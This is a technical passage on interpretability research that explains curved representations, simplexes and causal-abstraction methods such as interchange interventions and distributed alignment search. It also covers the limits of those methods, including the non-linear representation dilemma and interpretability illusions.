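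Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude that compare the number of characters in a line with the line's width. Before a head's matrices transform them, the vectors for a count and a width are most similar when the two are equal, but their cosine similarity reaches only about 0.25. Afterwards it reaches almost 1, and the best match for each width is a count slightly below it. The output of a single head doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, because it rises and then falls as the remaining space changes. The model adds the outputs of several heads, each with a different offset between count and width, so that each amount of remaining space has its own point on a curve in two dimensions.

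The last step is close to linear. The space left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Causal tests support this account. Setting the six-dimensional subspace to zero made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the model had written 42 characters of a 50-character line and was about to write "aluminum", which didn't fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, in only those six dimensions, could change whether the model broke the line.

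They also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. In records of changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where counting might restart. When they inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, the counting heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely next token. The most disruptive pairs were mostly related to code or separators.

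### Probabilities as points in a triangle

A network may also need to represent uncertainty about something it can't observe. Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. It prints the letter of its current state 80% of the time and each of the other letters 10% of the time. After printing a letter, it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others.

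An observer who starts with no idea of the state should assign probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% to the three states after seeing "A". The state may then change, which shifts the probabilities to 73%, 13.5% and 13.5%. If the next letter is "B", they become about 37.5%, 55.5% and 7%. Because the three probabilities add up to one, we can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state. This kind of shape is called a simplex, and for four states it is a tetrahedron.

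In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from hidden processes of this kind. As Levinson (2026) explains in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, the activations formed simplexes, with a hidden state at each corner and each point's position giving the probabilities of those states. The researchers knew what shape to expect because they had built the processes, but nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary text.

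Levinson therefore searched for simplexes in Gemma-2-9B, a language model trained on ordinary text. He grouped the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by direction, fitted a simplex to each group's activations and kept the 13 best candidates. The same method recovered all five known hidden processes in a trial on a small transformer.

A group of features can look like a triangle even if each feature just covers a different region of it. So Levinson mainly tested whether a point's position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the group's best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of the three groups built from random features did. Three is a small comparison set, since all three would still fail about 23% of the time if random groups passed as often as real ones.

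The steering results were weaker. Levinson pushed activations towards a chosen corner, and another language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's description. The eight groups clear enough to steer scored between 0.12 and 0.42, compared with 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups. Only one of these eight had also passed the prediction test. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, and it had the highest score, 0.42. So there is good evidence that transformers can learn simplexes, but only tentative evidence that language models learn them from ordinary text.

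### Position stored by size

In 2024, Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger found an encoding that depends on size instead of direction. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a single activation forward, to repeat a list of tokens. In the smallest networks, a token's position in the list determined the size of its contribution to the activation.

Suppose a single neuron stores two letters, each A or B. An A in the first position adds 1 to the neuron's activation, an A in the second position adds 0.1, and a B adds nothing.

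| Letters | Value | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, B | 0 | B | B |
| B, A | 0.1 | B | A |
| A, B | 1 | A | B |
| A, A | 1.1 | A | A |

A threshold at 0.5 reads the first letter without error. The second letter alternates as the value rises, like number in the earlier one-neuron example, so adding 0.1 changes it from B to A, but no single threshold can read it. A reader has to identify the first letter and subtract its contribution before reading the second. In a longer list, each token can likewise be read only after the larger contributions of other tokens are subtracted.

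The second letter also has no place of its own, so copying the neuron's value from another list replaces both letters.

For their causal test, Csordás and colleagues learned a scaling factor for each position and used it to replace one token with another. The results indicated that the smallest networks used only this encoding, while larger ones stored tokens linearly.

### Moving along the curve and cutting across it

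If a variable's values lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them usually leaves the curve. In May 2026, Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* illustrated the consequences with a simulated car in a valley. A network receives a picture of the car and an action, such as accelerating left or right, and predicts the next picture. Its first part, the encoder, turns each picture into 64 numbers, called activations. As the car's position changes, the activations trace a curve that bends back on itself.

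Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation in 20 steps from the point for the car at −0.4 to the point for the car at 0.4. When they followed the curve, the car in the decoded pictures moved smoothly up the hill. When they followed a straight line, the car became blurred or seemed to be in several places, then jumped to its final position.

The later layers have learned to produce pictures from activations on or near the curve. The average of two such activations may not represent any position of the car, let alone the one halfway between the two original positions. A straight line between two activations can also cross a distant part of the curve, making the car suddenly appear somewhere unrelated.

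This example is less conclusive than it looks, for two reasons. Goodfire's online demonstration makes each picture by blending the 20 nearest real ones, so a point far from the curve looks blurred whatever the network would do with it. In the paper, the researchers calculated the network's "behaviour" from how close each activation was to points on the activation curve. This almost guaranteed that distances along that curve would closely match distances along the behaviour curve. The correlation was 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances.

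Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's normal output probabilities. Then they moved activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the first curve or in a straight line.

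At each step, the distance between the output probabilities p and the nearest point q on the output curve is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. The last two columns of the table give the sum of this distance over the whole path, so lower is better. The two columns before them show how well distances between activations match distances between outputs.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
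|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, straight paths departed from normal outputs about 2.8 times as much as paths along the curve. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes words that weren't days became more likely than any single day.

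These jumps suggest that the real curve bends through more than two dimensions, since a flat circle wouldn't necessarily cause them. Suppose that each day's score is the dot product of the activation with that day's point on a circle of radius 1. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday still lead narrowly, scoring 0.20 each against 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. If the seven days had perpendicular directions instead, Monday and Thursday would each score 0.5 at that point and the other days zero, so the answer would switch directly from Monday to Thursday.

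Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The paths they found bent towards the activation curve. On a measure where 1 means a path lies exactly on that curve, these paths scored between 0.75 and 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

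However, the steering comparison wasn't quite even. Steering along the straight line replaced the entire activation with an average, while steering along the curve changed only 64 components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the curve's advantage may come from disturbing less of the activation. A straight line through the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

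The effect of moving an activation also depends on the layer. Layer 28 is close to the output, where small changes in an activation translate fairly directly into changes in probability. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. A small movement along the circle had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at a day in Llama, 6.7 times as much in Mistral-7B, and only 1.3 times as much in GPT-2 XL. Smooth changes at a late layer are therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between two days.

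To turn Monday into Thursday, it is enough to move in a straight line by adding the difference between their average activations. The curve matters for partial changes, which make more sense for a position or an estimate than for a weekday. In an example from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution and estimates their mean. Steering the estimate in a straight line also distorted the spread of the model's predictions, while steering along the curve in activation space kept the predictions much closer to the intended distribution.

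### What sparse autoencoders do to a curve

To follow a curve, researchers must first find it, but the most widely used tool for finding unnamed variables, the sparse autoencoder, returns straight directions. Goodfire gives the example of a curve in a language model for words that rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the curve from 23 features, but none of their automatic labels mentions rhyme. The labels include words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Port", the word "correlation" and human evolutionary history.

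On a circle, for example, four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to rebuild every point exactly, but nearly every point needs two of them at once. With 20 directions spaced evenly around the circle, a single direction can rebuild any point to within about 0.16 of the radius (sin 9°). Training favours using few directions at a time, which pushes an autoencoder with spare directions towards covering the circle in small pieces.

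Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes experiments with sparse autoencoders on artificial data containing spheres, doughnuts and other shapes. The autoencoder represented a shape in one of three ways, depending on how many directions it could use at once. Each feature covered a single spot, a few shared features acted as coordinates for the whole shape, or features covered overlapping regions of different sizes. Autoencoders trained on real networks produced overlapping regions. For example, on a curve for temperature, one feature is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat.

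Together, the features can still contain the whole curve. Goodfire groups features whose activity is statistically related, then examines the space that each group spans. This recovered several curves from Llama 3.1 8B without anyone naming the variables in advance. In Claude, the ten character-count features closely reconstructed the average activation for each of the 150 counts, with slight kinks near the features' directions. The autoencoder had kept the curve's shape, but its output didn't show that the ten features belonged together or what order they came in.

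Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of understanding a curve through separate features a "complexity tax", but they also credit those features with leading them to two variables, the count in the current line and the width of earlier lines. When they first tried probes and interventions alone, they didn't realise that they needed to distinguish the two.

The count features also appeared in autoencoders of different sizes, so a feature can recur reliably and still be one section of a curve. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of features recur in larger dictionaries, but recurrence alone doesn't show that a feature is a basic unit of the network.

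### How much the linear view can absorb

Defenders of the linear view can reply that a circle lies in a flat plane, and that a direction can still pick out each value on it. With seven evenly spaced days on a circle of radius 1, the dot product with Monday's point is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. Engels and colleagues accept much of this. They call their circles linear because the circles lie in a flat subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

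The reply works even better for the simplex. Each hidden state's probability is a weighted sum of a point's coordinates plus a constant, so we can use directions to read every point in the triangle, including its corners. The reply also applies to much of the character count example. The curve lies mostly in six dimensions, one direction gives the approximate count, and attention heads twist the curve by multiplying by a matrix.

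If each day of the week has its own direction, we also need the angles between the seven directions to see the order of the days. Similarly, we can know that the counts lie in a six-dimensional subspace without knowing how they are arranged inside it, and the attention heads that compare counts with line widths depend on that arrangement.

Reading a variable's value from a network's activations can be much easier than changing it. In the mountain-car network, a linear probe explains about 95% of the variance in the car's position, but following a straight path through activation space between two positions produces garbled pictures. Someone who checked only the probe would miss this problem.

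The small recurrent networks are the only case the reply doesn't cover at all. They encode tokens at different positions along the same directions, with different magnitudes, so no flat subspace contains the token at one position without also containing the others. These networks were very small and had an artificial task, and larger ones had linear encodings, but the small ones are still another counterexample to the strong version of the linear hypothesis.

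## Variables as causal roles inside the network

Some steps in an algorithm set a variable's value and later steps use it, so we can work out how changing the value partway through will change the result. In the fifth view, part of a network holds a variable if it plays the same causal role, meaning that changing that part affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm's result. The shape of the encoding doesn't matter in itself, so number could be stored as a radius or along a direction, provided later layers use it in the same way.

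This view is based on causal abstraction, a theory that relates detailed and simplified descriptions of any complex system. Researchers have also applied it to weather patterns and human brains, but it suits neural networks far better because researchers can measure and change every neuron exactly (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, *Causal Abstraction*, 2023).

### Intervening and translating in either order

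The theory describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention replaces the rules for some variables with fixed values and recomputes everything that depends on those variables. The network's variables are its neurons, and the algorithm's are quantities such as whether the first two objects are the same.

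An abstraction map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Another map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if

τ(result of running the network with intervention i) = result of running the algorithm with intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a translation. We can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm, and both routes must end in the same place. The network and the algorithm must also agree when nobody intervenes.

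### Hierarchical equality by hand

The standard example is a task from psychology in which someone sees four objects, a, b, c and d, and judges whether (a = b) = (c = d). The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. The obvious algorithm compares a with b and c with d, then compares the two results.

Researchers use an interchange intervention to test whether part of a network plays the role of "a = b". They run the network on one input, the source, and record the values in that part. Then they copy those values into a run on another input, the base. The copied values come from a real run, whereas the network may never produce an arbitrary setting such as zero.

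Suppose the objects are 0s and 1s, the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 1, 1). In the base, a = b is true and c = d is false, so the answer is no. In the source, a = b is false and c = d is true, so the answer is also no. If we copy the source's value of "a = b" into the base, both comparisons are false, and the algorithm's answer becomes yes. This pair is a good test because both inputs give no on their own, so copying the source's final answer could not produce a yes.

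Geiger, Harding and Icard wired a small network by hand to implement this algorithm. In a simplified version for 0s and 1s, the first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), h₃ = max(0, c − d), h₄ = max(0, d − c).

The later layers compute the difference between h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and the network answers yes if that difference is zero. When h₁ and h₂ are both zero, the abstraction map maps them to "a = b is true", and it treats h₃ and h₄ the same way for c = d.

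| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | a = b | c = d | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | true | false | no |
| Source (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | false | true | no |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | false | false | yes |

The network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Copying h₁ alone would also have worked for this pair, but not for every pair. If the source is (0, 1, 1, 1), the mismatch between a and b shows up in h₂, so copying only h₁ leaves the network's output at "no". One success is therefore weak evidence, so researchers try many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

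The map simplifies the network in three ways that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues identify in their general theory. It leaves out the neurons between the first layer and the output, merges h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and merges that variable's values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "false".

### Variables spread across neurons

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate groups of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

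h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so its output is always correct. For the base p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1, copying the value of p from the source should change the output to "true". But copying h₁ gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

The swap works if we first undo the rotation, so that the two coordinates are p and q. Copying the first coordinate and rotating again gives a total of 1.88, and the network outputs "true". Undoing the rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible function that re-describes activations so that separate coordinates stand for separate variables.

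For a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to learn it:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates k for each variable.
2. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the algorithm with the variable swapped to find the output that the network should give.
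3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the two activations by a rotation matrix R. Copy the chosen k coordinates from the source to the base, then rotate back.
4. Let the network finish from the new activation. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the algorithm's, leaving the network's own weights fixed.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

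If S is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activation in step 3 is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − S)Rh_base + SRh_source].

This method can isolate some variables that a linear probe can't read. In the signs encoding of the toy example, a₁ + a₂ is 2 or −2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, so no single threshold separates them. But suppose the next layer reads number from the size of a₁ + a₂, using the two extra neurons described earlier. Copying that coordinate from a plural sentence into any singular one then changes the number the layer reads to plural, and copying it from a singular sentence into a plural one does the reverse. The radius encoding has no such coordinate, and only copying the whole activation always works. The search therefore tests the weakest of the four linear claims, that a variable lies in a flat subspace.

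### Results by layer

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, representing each object as a random list of numbers. The network answered every test question correctly, including those about new objects. They compared three algorithms that would each solve the task. One computes both comparisons before combining them, one computes only a = b before the final step, and one only stores the identity of a. The scores below are for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight coordinates per variable. Guessing would score about 50%.

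| Algorithm and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons, learned rotation | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Only a = b, learned rotation | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of a, learned rotation | 52% | 53% | 51% |
| Both comparisons, best groups of neurons | 60% | 56% | 52% |

The last row shows the best result from searching groups of neighbouring neurons, across all the network sizes tried. A researcher who searched only these groups would have missed the algorithm in layer 1. By layer 2, the network has presumably begun to combine the two comparisons, so a rotation can isolate little of "a = b".

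Each learned score is the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Overfitting should be limited, because a 16-by-16 rotation has only 120 free parameters to fit to 640,000 pairs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment, scoring on held-out pairs, and also found a large drop by the third layer with linear maps.

A low score can mean that gradient descent got stuck, even when a good alignment exists. Training for a = b alone reached only 90% and missed a nearly perfect alignment in all three runs. We know that alignment existed because the rotation that scored 100% in the row above isolates both comparisons, including a = b.

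A high score can also mislead, because a swap may copy more than the intended variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found this in a BERT model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". At layer 9, they used a rotation to isolate coordinates for whether one word implies the other, and swapping those coordinates matched the algorithm 100% of the time. But a further rotation within those coordinates isolated the identity of one of the words, scoring up to 98%. Copying two words also copies the relation between them, so the swap could succeed even if that layer had not computed the relation. The same check on the equality network scored about 51%, which suggests that its coordinates hold the comparison itself.

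### Price checks in a language model

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. Its activations have 4,096 numbers, too many to try every k, so the researchers also used training to set k, the number of coordinates. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price was between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

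Researchers tested four algorithms that Alpaca might use, each of which stores different information before producing an answer. Suppose the base prompt asks whether $3 is between $2 and $5, and the source prompt asks whether $6 is between $4 and $8. If Alpaca stores whether the price is above the lower bound, copying that value from the source to the base changes nothing, because it is true in both prompts. If Alpaca stores the bounds themselves, copying them should change the answer to no, since $3 is not between $4 and $8.

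| What the algorithm stores | Best score, learned rotation | Approximate score, random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| That, and whether it is below the upper bound | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the bounds | 70% | 60% |
| The bounds | 72% | 60% |

The two algorithms that check the price against a bound clearly fit Alpaca better. A score can exceed Alpaca's own 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. The two checks appeared around layer 10, at a position shortly after the price in the prompt, and the model later copied them to the last position before its answer. Successful runs used only 5–10% of the activation for each variable.

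The alignment also worked on new prompts. A rotation learned with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 scored 95% with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. Scores fell only to 83% when irrelevant text came before the question or the prompt asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". In an untrained copy of the model, the search reached 69%, little better than always giving the most common answer, and its score dropped to zero in every test with new prompts. The transfer results are therefore better evidence than the original scores that the search found something Alpaca had learned.

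Wu and colleagues note that the search can miss variables encoded in a highly nonlinear way, and that researchers can test only the algorithms they think of. An algorithm with a perfect score would correctly describe how the network works, but other descriptions might also be correct.

### Starting without the whole algorithm

Interchange intervention accuracy uses only the algorithm's output after a swap. The method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* therefore requires the researcher to supply only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them.

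For a multiple-choice question, the list is the question's option labels in order. Suppose the base has the labels X, C, P and A, with the second option correct, and the source has K, B, Q and D, with the fourth correct. If the copied coordinates carry the position of the correct option, the model should switch from C to A. The researcher doesn't need to know either correct answer, because training searches for coordinates that give each base label the probability the model gave to the source label in the same position.

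With the same data and amount of training, the method performed about as well as distributed alignment search on a public benchmark. Its main advantage appeared when the model answered incorrectly. In an experiment on science questions, Gemma 2 2B answered the source question incorrectly in 111 test pairs. After the swap, the base output followed the model's own choice on the source question in 86% of these pairs, compared with 72% when the researchers had trained the coordinates on correct answers. This makes sense because a swap copies what the model has computed, whether or not it is right.

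The researchers also trained a controller that changes the coordinates without a source prompt. It made the model choose the requested option in 94.8% of new multiple-choice cases. For the carried digit in two-digit addition, it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The list also saves little work in addition, because it has to contain the sum with and without the carry, and writing those down requires solving the problem.

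Someone still has to name the variable. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the variables and the algorithm together from the activations. They assume that neurons affect later neurons only through a small number of hidden factors, and prove that these factors form a causal abstraction of the neurons. Many sets of factors could fit the same network, so they also assume that each factor has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that affects only that factor and at least one affected only by it. This makes the pattern of connections unique, apart from the order of the factors, but the factors' values remain ambiguous. For example, if the factors are weighted sums of neurons, their scale and zero point are arbitrary.

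On artificial data with known factors, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the real ones in cases where theory allows a perfect match up to scale. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to judge whether numbers up to a million were divisible by 6 and searched for three factors in their 96 neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even.

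The evidence that the networks check divisibility by 3 is much weaker. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, the factors scored 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and 0.32 for divisibility by 3. The two properties have a correlation of 0.63, so a factor that followed only the final answer would score about 0.35 for divisibility by 3. The networks may have solved the task in some other way. The method also requires researchers to choose the number of factors in advance and interpret each one afterwards. Saulus and colleagues have not yet tried it on large networks or used the factors to control a network's output.

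### What it takes to implement a computation

Philosophers have long asked when a physical system carries out a computation. An early answer required only that the system's states could be mapped to the computation's states so that both followed the same sequence. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this requirement is so loose that it becomes trivial to say a system carries out a computation. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those in the computation.

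Geiger, Harding and Icard make this response precise with causal abstraction. In their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can re-describe the system reversibly so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it. They hold that a causal explanation shows what would happen if things were different. A causal abstraction does this, showing for example that the network would have answered yes if a and b had not matched. It also gives meaning to internal states. Two neurons can stand for "a and b are the same" because a and b determine their values and later layers use them as the algorithm uses that comparison.

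Mistakes are harder to explain. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and gives the wrong answer. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, but the wrong answer would then count as correct. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that we might still prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, because it predicts behaviour better or because a larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it.

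The account also depends on which re-descriptions we allow. Suppose a circuit has two internal bits, one for whether a = b and one for the final answer, which it computes from all four inputs in one step. No part of the circuit stores whether c = d, but c = d is true exactly when the two bits agree, just as number depends on whether two signs agree in the signs encoding. We can therefore re-describe the two bits as "a = b" and "c = d", and the circuit then implements the usual algorithm. Intervening on these variables is awkward, though, because to make "a = b" false without affecting "c = d", we have to set the first bit to false and rewire the second to show whether c and d differ. Sutter and colleagues proved much more generally that if any reversible re-description is allowed, then under mild assumptions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

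Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this consequence. They count even a strange re-description as implementation because a researcher can use it to control the system, but they don't think it always provides a good explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we should expect the child to succeed with up and down arrows too. This prediction assumes that arrows can produce the same internal state for "same" that faces do. A re-description foreign to how the system works gives us little reason to expect that.

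Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that a good explanation needs limits on the mapping as well as a match between causal roles, and that the right limits may differ between brains and networks, and between tasks. As some support for linear maps, they cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with such maps helped to predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. But linear maps can't be the right limit for every network, because some small recurrent networks store a token's position by size.

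## Does a successful intervention show that the variable is there?

Researchers find the coordinates to swap by training an alignment map to make the swaps succeed. A high interchange intervention accuracy may therefore partly reflect the map's expressive power, not just whether the coordinates hold the algorithm's variable.

### A map with no limits

With no limit on the map, a perfect score is always possible. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues, that a network then implements every algorithm for the task it solves, has five assumptions:

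1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts, and of images with a fixed number of pixels and colours.
2. In every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes the later layers give that answer, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
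5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a network trained on hierarchical equality, the task of judging whether (a = b) = (c = d), and found no two identical activations. The third assumption is less certain, because some language models may have words in their vocabulary that they can never rank first.

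The second assumption lets the map work as a lookup table. If the objects in hierarchical equality are 0s and 1s, there are 16 possible inputs and so 16 different activations. Suppose the map turns each activation into two coordinates, both equal to the input's number, so that input 3 becomes (3, 3) and input 7 becomes (7, 7). We say the first coordinate stands for "a = b". It does determine whether a = b, because it identifies the whole input.

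Copying the first coordinate from input 7 into input 3 gives (7, 3), which no input produces. The map must turn this pair back into an activation, and we can choose which one. We work out whether the algorithm would answer yes or no after the swap, then choose an unused activation that makes the network give that answer. Once we do this for all 240 mixed pairs, every swap succeeds.

The network may never compare a with b. It only has to keep the inputs distinct and have some activation for each answer, while the table supplies the rest of the algorithm. We could just as easily fill in a table for an algorithm that stores the identity of a. The general proof extends this idea to an infinite list of inputs. Activations form a continuum, so there are always enough unused ones to fill the table.

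### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps. They compared linear maps with nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks, which can bend activation space as well as rotate it. In networks trained on an equality task, the nonlinear maps isolated the comparisons almost perfectly in every layer, while the linear maps did worse by the third layer.

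The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on equality networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. The random layer probably preserved enough information about the four objects for the map to learn to compare them itself. Memorised pairs can't explain the score, because the test used new inputs.

The second task was to pick out the indirect object of a sentence. After "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters.

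Nonlinear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models after training, even though those models never learn the task, but the scores were lower than before training. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training.

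A model that can't do the task can get a perfect score because the score counts only runs with a swap. In those runs, the map determines the activation that the later layers receive, so it can supply the answer. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these models, but the experiments show that the same problem occurs with them.

### What training can actually find

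Sutter and colleagues stress that proving a map exists doesn't show that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples, or that it will work on new inputs. They describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

In one experiment, they tried to align the equality network with an algorithm that only stores the identity of a. By the theorem, a perfect map exists, but the one they trained scored about 50% on new inputs and at most 55% on its 1.28 million training examples. With only 1,000 training examples, it scored over 99% on them, so the map could apparently memorise a small training set but not a large one.

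The choice of names in the test sentences also mattered for the Pythia models. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still reached 100% with a nonlinear map and a fairly high score with a linear one. The perfect score on the untrained model therefore seems to have depended on familiar names, while the trained model had something that carried over to new names.

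Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, they can find every algorithm in every network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and say there is no principled way to decide how much complexity a higher score justifies. They compare it to the older debate over how powerful a probe should be, which ended without agreement.

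Even with a limited map, more than one algorithm may fit. As Sutter and colleagues report, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. A perfect score for "a = b" therefore doesn't rule out a perfect score for a rival variable. Researchers have to test the rivals too, preferably with swaps for which the algorithms predict different answers.

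### Interpretability illusions

Linear maps are far too limited to hold a large lookup table, but they can mislead in another way. A swap along a direction can succeed only if the two inputs have different values along that direction and changing the value can affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a single direction can meet both requirements by combining two unrelated directions, one along which the inputs differ and another that can affect the output.

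Their toy network shows how. It takes in a number x and should return the same number. Its three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first neuron varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it, so Makelov and colleagues would call its direction disconnected. The second neuron could change the output but is always zero, so its direction is dormant. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

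Now we swap along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base input is 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the source input is 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation, giving (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect this output if the direction held x, but the swap did not change the third neuron, which normally carries x. The output changed because the two inputs differ in the first neuron, and swapping along this direction turned part of that difference into activation in the second.

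Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common in the blocks of neurons between a transformer's attention layers, because the matrix applied to each block's activations discards many directions. In GPT-2, they found a direction in one such block that seemed to encode the order of the names in the indirect-object task, although earlier work had found that the block contributed almost nothing to the answer. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model used that one.

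The illusion may also explain a result from Hase and colleagues, who found that changing a model's weights in one layer can change a fact the model states, even if that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of this kind, so the edit may work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The dispute over whether it is an illusion

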